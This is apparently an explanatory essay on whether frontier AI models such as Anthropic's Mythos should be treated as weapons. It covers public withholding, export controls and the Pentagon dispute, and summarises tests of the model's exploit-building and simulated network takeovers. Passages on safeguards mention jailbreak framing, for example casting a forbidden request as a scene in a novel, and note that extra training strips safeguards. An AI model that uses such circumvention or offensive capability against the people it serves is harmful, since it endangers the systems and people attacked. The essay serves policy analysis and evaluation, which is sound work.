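# AI models compared to weapons: keeping them from the public and the case for military use

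## What does it mean to compare an AI model to a weapon?

A few companies build AI models that can write software, search it for security holes and work for hours on a task without help. One of them is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In spring 2026 it decided that its newest model, Mythos Preview, was too capable to offer to everyone, and gave it only to selected organisations. Journalists, officials, a rival executive and Anthropic's own chief executive have compared AI this capable to a weapon, most often a nuclear one.

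Comparing an AI model to a weapon raises two questions. If a model is too dangerous for the public, why should any military have it? And if the military may have it, should the company that built it or the government set the terms? The second question became practical in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two limits that the company wanted to keep on military use of Claude.

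### Models, weights and access

A model is a computer program that learned its abilities from data. Training adjusted many billions of numbers, called weights, until the program produced useful text and code. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further.

Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once the weights are out. Opponents of restriction agree that release can't be undone. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI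 teaching group fast.ai, argued that a general-purpose device can always do harm in somebody's hands, so the only sure way to prevent misuse is to let nobody use the model directly and to offer a narrow service like ChatGPT instead. The essay used this argument to warn against restrictions.

Here, "withholding" a model means that its developer chooses not to offer it, or some of its abilities, to the general public. Some users can usually still get the model. Under vetted access, the developer or a government approves each user. Mythos Preview was released this way, as a hosted service for companies such as Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase and several dozen other organisations.

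A military can therefore "have" a model in more than one sense. It may have an account on a hosted service, run the model inside a classified computer system, or own a copy of the weights. Before the dispute, US officials used Claude through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and through software from the defence contractor Palantir, according to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The type of access affects who sets the terms, because a customer has to ask the developer to lift its restrictions, while someone who holds the weights can try to train them away.

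### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Those restrictions are called safeguards, and they consist of training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his company, Anthropic, trains Claude on a written set of principles with a few absolute prohibitions, one of which covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Training can fail because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A crude one presents a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. Amodei concedes that every model can be jailbroken, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also run a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. In some models the classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users, and Amodei worries that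 competitors will drop theirs to save money.

Safeguards let a developer withhold part of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology. On the same day it launched Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a question to Fable 5 triggered a safeguard, the system passed it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Such safeguards may not stop a determined user, but they give developers an option between releasing a model in full and keeping it from the public entirely.

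### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Policy writers call such technology dual-use, a term with two meanings. In older usage, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications, like a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles. In newer usage, common in debates about biology and AI, it is something people can use for good or harm. The two meanings often coincide, but a military use can be beneficial, as when a navy uses a model to repair its hospital's records system, and a civilian use can be harmful, as when a gang uses the same model to extort money from a hospital.

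Mythos Preview is dual-use in both senses for the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, which announced the vetted-access programme, attributes the model's skill at security to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos applies a general ability to finding weaknesses and working out how to exploit them, and was not built for cyber work. Defenders can then fix those weaknesses, and attackers can use them to break in.

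The two meanings are easy to confuse. Someone who argues that an AI model belongs with the armed forces because it could do great harm has switched from the newer meaning to the older one. There may be a good reason to connect the two, but it needs a separate argument.

### Three purposes of the comparison

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and judges that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. People draw different lessons from the nuclear comparison. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. Others look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency for ways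 to restrain AI.

The word "weapon" covers things that the law treats very differently. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Treaties forbid even states from having biological weapons. Anyone who calls a model a weapon therefore has to say which kind they mean and what they want the comparison to support. In the debate over Anthropic, people have used it to support three things.

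**Limits on exports.** In January 2026 the US government was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors, which run AI systems, to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, interviewed at the World Economic Forum in Davos, called this crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was comparing the chips to weapons, not Claude. In his essay, Amodei explains at length that he is worried about what China could build with them. He regards chips and the tools for making them as the main bottleneck to powerful AI, and fears that an autocracy with such AI could repress its own people completely and overpower other countries. Because this argument is about a rival government, it would be equally strong or weak if every private user of AI were harmless. It also doesn't depend on the nuclear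 comparison. In a June 2026 interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he made the case again by saying only that a Chinese lead in AI would be bad for America and for democracy.

That same month, the US government applied an export control to finished models. Export controls are legal limits on giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

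**Limits on public release.** The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, in its own words, called Mythos "an extremely dangerous weapon in the wrong hands" and gave this as the reason ordinary users could not have it. In the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities, and the Glasswing announcement does not call the model a weapon. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, mocked the comparison by describing Anthropic as a company that had built a bomb and was now offering selected customers a bomb shelter for $100 million. He still granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

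Smith means the comparison seriously, and he fears what private users might do. He thinks AI agents, models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, will soon be more powerful than any gun, if they are not already. He imagines a furious teenager who jailbreaks a coding agent and has it design a lethal virus and find a laboratory to make it. He also raises the obvious objection that the public may own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd with one, because the economy depends on them.

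**State control.** US law does not let private companies build nuclear weapons. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) raised this with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and asked why a company should then build AI for profit. Thompson observed that people use the nuclear comparison to argue for export controls, government attention and international cooperation, but drop it when it would mean taking AI out of private hands. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He sees the job as working out with the government which products must not leave the factory. On this view, the comparison applies to only part of what a model can do.

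That answer is reasonable, but it leaves open who runs the factory. Smith argues more bluntly that no state can let a private company own something as powerful as a nuclear bomb, because a state has to keep its monopoly on force. Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, reaches much the same conclusion by taking Amodei's Davos remark literally.

Each of these arguments depends on a different fact. The case for export limits holds only if a rival state could gain a dangerous advantage from AI. The case against public release holds only if a private person could use a model to do serious harm that safeguards would not stop. The case for state control, at least as Smith and Ben Thompson make it, holds only if the model's owner would have enough power to threaten the state. A model could easily be dangerous enough to withhold from the public without giving its owner anywhere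 near that much power. Thompson grants in Stratechery that current models do not rival the US military; his argument is about where they are heading.

Sometimes a speaker compares AI models to weapons and listeners infer what the comparison is meant to justify. On 30 June 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of leading models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* places the remark in a speech about how fast the agency was adopting new technology, having cut the time for adopting a new tool from nearly three years to about six months. *Digital nuclear weapons*, in the Romanian newspaper Bursa, presents the same speech as a justification for unprecedented control over access to models. The two readings are compatible,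 since a government may want a weapon for itself and want to keep it from everyone else. This is why critics of withholding models suspect that one aim leads to the other.

### Four conclusions about military use

Suppose that the comparison holds, at least for some models. People then draw conclusions about the military that differ a good deal in strength:

1. The developer may supply the model to its own country's military.
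2. The developer must supply the model to that military.
3. The developer may not set limits on how the military uses the model.
4. The state may take control of the model or of the company that made it.

Some people accept the first of these claims but not the last. Amodei accepts that a developer may supply its own military and thinks there is a strong reason to do so. In his essay, he favours arming democracies with AI, "carefully and within limits", because he sees no other way to counter autocracies. But he does not accept that the developer must give up its limits, and in the dispute with the Pentagon he refused to drop two of them, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons.

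A company's freedom to refuse the military's business does not necessarily give it the right to write policy into the contract once it takes that business. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Noahpinion quotes, comes close to this view. He thinks that private firms probably should not try to impose such terms and that the military probably should not agree to them. But he thought the government should have responded by canceling the contract. It instead threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Ball saw that threat as an attack on private property.

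A claim about how far a government is entitled to control AI is easily mistaken for a forecast of what it will do. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, was making a forecast when he said that an industry which takes white-collar jobs and also defies the military will end up nationalised. He may be right, but that wouldn't make nationalisation a good thing. State control also comes in degrees. Amodei says the Pentagon threatened to force the removal of Claude's safeguards in the two disputed areas by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government would then have decided how the model behaved, while Anthropic still owned it.

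## How far is an AI model like a weapon?

People who call an AI model a weapon usually have a nuclear bomb in mind. Others compare models to guns, germs, encryption software or factories, and the choice of analogy affects which problems people notice. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. According to his survey, calling AI a weapon draws policymakers' attention to proliferation and terrorist attacks, while calling it "the new electricity" draws their attention to industry and inequality. He warns that an analogy can leave out an important trait of a technology or suggest one that it lacks.

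Such gaps are easier to see when every comparison uses the same questions. Does the thing have one purpose or many? Does it need scarce materials? How much does it cost to copy? Does it also help defenders? Can its maker still control it after delivery? The table gives rough answers, with separate rows for hosted and open-weight models because they differ so much on copying and control.

| | Purposes | Scarce materials | Copying | Value for defence | Maker's control after delivery |
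|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | One | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Each bomb needs new material | Deters by threat of retaliation | Little, apart from coded locks |
| Firearm or tank | Few | None for a gun; heavy industry for a tank | Someone must manufacture each one | Yes | None |
| Dangerous pathogen | Research or harm | A sample, equipment and skill | Reproduces itself | Research on it can lead to vaccines | None once it spreads |
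| Encryption software | Many | None | Almost free | Its main use | None once the code is public |
| Factory | Many | Machines and capital | Expensive | Can make defensive goods | The owner decides what leaves |
| Hosted AI model | Very many | Advanced chips | Users never receive the weights | High for software, less clear for biology | Developer can refuse requests and close accounts |
| Open-weight AI model | Very many | Advanced chips to train, fewer to run | Almost free | Same as for a hosted model | None |

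### Purposes and materials

Inspectors can usually tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one, even though both split atoms. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains that a reactor can produce electricity without bomb-grade uranium. The United States has therefore sought agreements under which nearly 50 countries would accept nuclear fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no comparable line between peaceful and dangerous uses. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate "mode" that an inspector could look for.

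Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conclude from this generality that AI is "not a weapon at all". In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they grant that AI might help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, but argue that having more people with physics PhDs might too, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The comparison fits a government's weapons programme better than a lone attacker, because a PhD takes years to earn and stays with one person, while a model can help anyone who can get it to answer.

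Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. Klyman and Piliero consider this the one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, because few organisations can get enough chips to train a leading model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states track high-end chips much as they track fissile material, and guard the weights of the most advanced models like other sensitive information. It also recommends that AI companies detect malicious use, as DNA-synthesis firms do when they screen orders for known pathogens.

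Some supporters of chip controls admit that the nuclear comparison has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them sets out the case for governing chips but includes the caveats that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Horowitz and Kahn add that smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and that better algorithms can do more with the same hardware. A bomb also uses up its uranium, whereas a developer can train one model after another on the same chips. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of leading models, but they do much less to limit the use of a model that already exists.

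The nuclear comparison still has some use. Hatz argues that even a poor fit can be instructive, because it can show that a nuclear policy won't work for AI.

### Copying, defence and control

Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow and send the file to anyone. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats this ease of copying as the main difference between AI and nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. It also makes models harder to regulate. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically worked far less well for software and data than for physical goods.

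Encryption software is a closer match here. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues noted that both encryption and AI run on general-purpose hardware, have no physical form, serve many legitimate purposes and can protect as well as harm. They suggested that governments might end up controlling the two in much the same way. A pathogen is similar in other respects, since it copies itself and nobody can recall it. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) finds biological research a better parallel than nuclear science, because nuclear science takes a determined government and closely monitored materials, while private companies and even individual researchers can work on language models.

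Encryption and pathogens differ in their offence-defence balance, meaning whether they help attackers or defenders more. AI can resemble either one, depending on the subject. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss software in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

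There is less reason to expect this in biology. Maas observes that disclosing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, but that AI may exploit weaknesses in society that are much more expensive or even impossible to fix. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, while developing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population takes far longer. A single model could therefore be mostly protective in one field and mostly dangerous in another, a difference the word "weapon" doesn't convey.

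Hosted AI looks least like a weapon in how much control its maker keeps after delivery. Gibbons points out that AI does its harm when people misuse a model that a company has deployed, and she quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to a public release. Their point applies fully to open weights. But a company that hosts its model can still monitor its use, intervene, and change its filters when users discover a jailbreak, whereas a gunmaker can't see where a customer is aiming or switch off the rifle.

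Klyman and Piliero doubt that even closed developers can offer governments much assurance, because a little extra training removes a model's safeguards. That training requires either the model's weights or a service through which the developer lets customers adjust the model. Theft of the weights is therefore a serious danger, but the developer can monitor the service or refuse to sell it.

### Smith's case that agents are weapons

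Noah Smith's March 2026 argument in Noahpinion starts from the shift from chatbots to agents. He grants that it made little sense to call a chatbot a weapon, because it could teach people to do something terrible or try to talk them into it, but they still had to do it themselves. Agents can carry out the task. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay posted on an internet forum, distinguishes three worries: AI that widens access to existing weapons, AI that helps to design new ones, and AI that does the attacking. Chatbots raised the first two, and Smith thinks agents have added the third.

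Smith builds on Amodei's observation that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the world has been fairly safe because few people have the ability. Amodei feared that a model would teach the missing skills to someone with the motive. Smith thinks this fear doesn't go far enough, because someone with an agent may not need to learn anything. In his example of the furious teenager, the agent even gets the laboratory to mail the teenager a sample of the virus.

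Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attack depends on many steps after the design, including getting materials, using specialised equipment and applying know-how that people mostly learn through practice. Smith's example still depends on a laboratory, whose staff do all of this and then post the result to a teenager. Better screening of orders would stop him whether he got the design from an agent or a textbook.

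The design step may well get easier. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, predicts people will soon take biological questions to agents, which will use specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of those tools are open-source and lack guardrails. If he is right, the developer of the agent will control only part of the process, and the laboratory will matter even more as a place to stop an attack. Smith's virus example supports policing laboratories at least as strongly as it supports licensing agents.

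The reply is much weaker against hacking. Smith also imagines agents that crash cars, turn industrial robots against people or send military units false warnings of an attack. In these cases the attacker needs no laboratory, because the machines are already in place and connected to a network. The danger an agent poses therefore depends partly on which systems other people have made accessible to it.

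Smith then asks why the law should restrict agents less than guns or tanks. He is slightly wrong about tanks, because US federal law lets a private owner register a working tank gun as a "destructive device", with official approval, though some states forbid it. This doesn't weaken his argument, since it shows that the law has options between free sale and an outright ban, and vetted access to a model is a similar option.

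Cars complicate his argument, because society tolerates them for the sake of the economy and he thinks agents also promise enormous productivity gains. But he suspects the real reason agents are left alone is that nobody has yet used one for a spectacular attack. People didn't see how destructive an airliner could be until September 2001. One of his readers gave the newer example of radio-controlled planes, which were a harmless hobby before drones developed from them began destroying oil refineries.

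The airliner example favours a milder policy than his title suggests. After the attacks, which killed thousands of people, governments strengthened cockpit doors and searched passengers more thoroughly, but they left the planes with the airlines and let the public keep flying. They responded seriously to the danger without regulating airliners as weapons.

### Clark's factory

Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark why private firms may build AI for profit if the law bars them from building nuclear weapons. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes both scooters and nuclear weapons. He argued that earlier industries built specific technologies for specific purposes, while AI can become anything, so society has never had to govern such a factory. Thompson then pressed him on why people apply the nuclear comparison almost everywhere except to private ownership.

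Clark answered with an example of how a company and the government could run such a factory together. For years Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, to assess its models' knowledge of nuclear technology. The company then used the findings to design tests and to avoid releasing models with knowledge of nuclear weapons. Clark thinks companies should look for other areas like this and remove the dangerous abilities with the government's help. He says most of the industry is moving in the same direction, including on biological weapons.

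Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case. Hardly anyone outside government needs to design a warhead, so a company that blocks the subject loses few customers. Clark admits that biology is harder, since an ability that could greatly speed up research may be too dangerous to offer to everyone. Hacking may be the hardest, because a model that is good at fixing code will also be good at breaking it. A model is also harder to guard than a factory. A factory makes what its owner has planned, but a model makes whatever a user asks for, within seconds, so its safeguards have to judge each request separately.

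Clark answers only part of Thompson's challenge. He explains why nobody should treat a spreadsheet assistant like a warhead, but no government would let a private factory make nuclear weapons just because it also made scooters. Clark says that only governments should control nuclear weapons, so his defence of private ownership depends on companies removing the parts of their models that resemble such weapons. A model without those parts is an ordinary commercial product, but Thompson's challenge still applies if companies fail to remove them or keep an unrestricted version for themselves and selected customers.

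*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, an essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, describes how this happened to Anthropic. AI companies had spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons, which cast them as its responsible stewards. The US government then accepted that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked, but rejected the idea that the companies should do the checking. The essay also suggests that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. That may be true, but a self-interested argument can still be correct, and the government's conclusion depends on the nuclear comparison being sound as much as the companies' did.

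### Patel's comparison with industrialisation

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, rejects the nuclear comparison. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including chemical weapons and aerial bombardment. Free societies restricted those products without giving the state a right to requisition any factory or destroy any business that refused to cooperate. Patel wants the same for AI, with bans on destructive uses that would also be unacceptable from a human, such as cyberattacks, and laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

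The approach has much in common with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They too prefer preparing society for harm to drastic controls on the technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) admires their essay but worries that AI may stop resembling earlier inventions if it learns to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses".

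Patel's comparison has a problem even if AI never improves itself. Industrial countries made their dangerous products in separate buildings, so a government could shut a nerve gas plant and leave the textile mill next door alone. But a leading AI model holds all its abilities in the same set of weights, and its developers may never have set out to create the dangerous ones. According to an analysis published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, advanced hacking abilities emerged from training models to do software engineering, and training them for biological research will likewise enable them to help design chemical and biological weapons.

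Even if one model contains every dangerous ability at once, Patel's ban still makes sense as law, because a cyberattack is a crime whatever tool the attacker used and whatever else that tool can do. The ban is weaker as protection because it mostly works by punishing people afterwards. That may deter a company or a thief, but it won't deter someone who wants to bring down civilisation. The nerve gas plant was easier to deal with because the authorities could close it before any gas came out.

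A developer that hosts its model can do something similar by blocking one class of requests, as Anthropic does with its classifier for biological weapons. The model keeps all its abilities, but the public gets access to only some of them. A developer that releases the weights can't do this, because anyone who downloads them gets every ability, and the law can then be used only against people who misuse them. Under Patel's approach, there are therefore still good reasons to withhold some weights, even if there is no reason for the state to take over the company that made them.

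Having every ability in one model strengthens his case against a takeover, because a state that seizes a model for its hacking skills also gains control of a tool that people use to write invoices, teach children and complain about the government. Anyone who argues that the state must take the whole model because the dangerous part can't be separated from the rest would have to show that safeguards and ordinary contracts can't contain the danger, and a list of frightening abilities isn't enough to show that.

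Patel also makes an argument that does not depend on industrialisation. He says the government had no need to override one company's property rights because it could have signed a contract with any of about half a dozen competitors. He concedes that a private company should not be in charge if it became the only one able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and could use its lead to take over the world. But he expects many companies to stay close to the front, and his argument depends on that forecast. If the forecast is right, withholding one model is also unlikely to keep a dangerous ability from the public for long. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those open to everyone.

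### Which likenesses matter

The important properties for decisions about public release are how easily others can copy the model, whether the developer keeps control of it, whom its abilities help, and what physical steps a user must still take to cause serious harm. An open-weight model with strong biological abilities would resemble a pathogen in these respects, except that a user would still need a laboratory to cause harm. A hosted model that finds software flaws is closer to a fuzzer whose use the developer can restrict. A developer can have good reason to hold back either model, at least for a while, even if it is nothing like a nuclear bomb.

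The case for state control depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons in particular. Private companies build America's fighter jets and missiles, and the government decides who may buy them, so a weapon doesn't have to be publicly owned. Nuclear bombs are exceptional because even one changes a country's position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn call their strategic value binary, because a country either has them or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, like that of an engine. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting lead. Unless something like that happens, a government can treat a leading AI company much as it treats an aircraft maker.

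A developer keeps control over a model it hosts, which makes the model safer to offer to the public because the company can cut off a customer who misuses it. But an army sees that control as a weakness in its supplies. Patel defends Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits, yet he says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down the deal too, because a military can't let a private company hold a "kill switch" on technology it has come to rely on.

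## How much harm can current models help people do?

Anyone who wants to keep a model from the public assumes it would help someone do serious harm that they couldn't do without it. Researchers call this help uplift, and the most direct way to measure it resembles a drug trial. They give two similar groups the same difficult task and let only one group use the model. If 10% of people succeed with a search engine alone and 25% succeed with the model as well, the model has made success two and a half times as likely.

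Few tests of dangerous abilities use human participants, because such trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. In cybersecurity, researchers usually let the model attempt the task alone and count its successes. That is a reasonable shortcut, because a model that can break into a computer by itself needs little skill from its user. But it doesn't measure how much the model adds to what a person could already do. A professional hacker may only save time with such a model, while a beginner may gain a new ability. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, so a test of the model alone reveals much less.

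### Tests of Mythos Preview

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit because they are too minor or because other defences block attacks.

The best-known figure about Mythos Preview, widely reported in the press, is that it built 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 built two. Those numbers are correct and come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's own security researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). The 181 exploits include repeated successes on the same flaws. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos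 Preview therefore succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%, on flaws that Firefox's makers had already fixed in the next version. A footnote by Carlini and colleagues adds that the target lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker facing a normal, updated copy of Firefox would have had much more to do.

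The comparison between the two models is still informative because both attacked the same weakened target. Later tests restored some of the defences. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and left V8's sandbox switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while no other model in the same set-up did so with any of them. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts.

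The size of the jump depends a lot on the test. In ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 flaws with defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had its models attack simulated smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next model. Its lead was roughly ninetyfold in one test, tenfold in another and less than twofold in a third. The ninetyfold figure is so high mainly because the older model scored almost nothing.

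Someone already knew about each of those flaws. To test its models on new ones, Anthropic ran them on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on five levels, the highest being complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level in ten programs that had every available fix installed.

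The closest thing to evidence of uplift in Anthropic's account is an anecdote about engineers at the company with no formal security training, who asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. The anecdote includes no comparison group or count of failures, and people who write software at an AI company are not typical beginners. A month later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users in real-world settings found such models may still need significant human expertise. Both accounts could be true, because getting one exploit from a model is much easier than making all the decisions involved in a whole attack against a particular company.

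The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, came closer to simulating a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that required breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to a simulated company network and told it to take over the entire network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model completed the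 first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

These networks were easy targets in some ways, because they had no staff or software defending them and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had a way into the network, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. That limit is more reassuring for a bank with a security team that watches its systems all night than for a school or a small clinic.

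### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

Sceptics point out that cheaper models can find many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. The academic paper "Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery" found that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could rediscover some of them under controlled conditions, according to TechRadar. Mythos Preview also examined curl, a very widely used piece of data-transfer software, after other AI tools had already searched it. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

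If this is right, Anthropic may have found so much partly because it searched so hard. Its own figures give this some support. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost almost $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. A cheaper model might have found the flaw too, given enough runs.

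The rediscovery results are also limited, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in an entire operating system, and a researcher who knows the answer can easily narrow the search without meaning to. Curl is an unusual case because so many people and programs had already checked it. The result shows that Mythos Preview had little left to find in curl, but it is weaker evidence about less closely examined software.

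The number of flaws a model finds is a poor guide to the number of attacks it makes possible, because finding a flaw is different from building an attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many large services use to process video, but the company's researchers thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that separates customers from one another on shared cloud machines, but it failed when it tried to build an exploit.

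There is good evidence of a real jump in models' ability to build exploits. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that part of the argument over Mythos came from a mix-up between versions. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

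Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model with the same budget might have produced a similar rise. Epoch AI thinks the advantage was mostly that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

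Even the second of those advantages is uncertain. Contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But in a set of 27 findings discussed by Help Net Security, 14 had the wrong rating, and 13 of those were too high. Both samples are small compared with the thousands of flaws the model reported. Someone with a long queue of bug reports would probably still want a person to check the top-rated one before setting other work aside to fix it.

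Attackers may not need to find new flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) described tests of Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public after the model's training data ended. The model turned such flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Companies often take weeks to install a fix, and until now they could count on most attackers being slow too. The risk to these companies is much the same whether or not a cheaper model could have found the flaws first.

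### Newer models

The newest Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test of Mythos 5.2 therefore measures what Fable's users could do if they got past the safeguards, rather than what they can ordinarily do.

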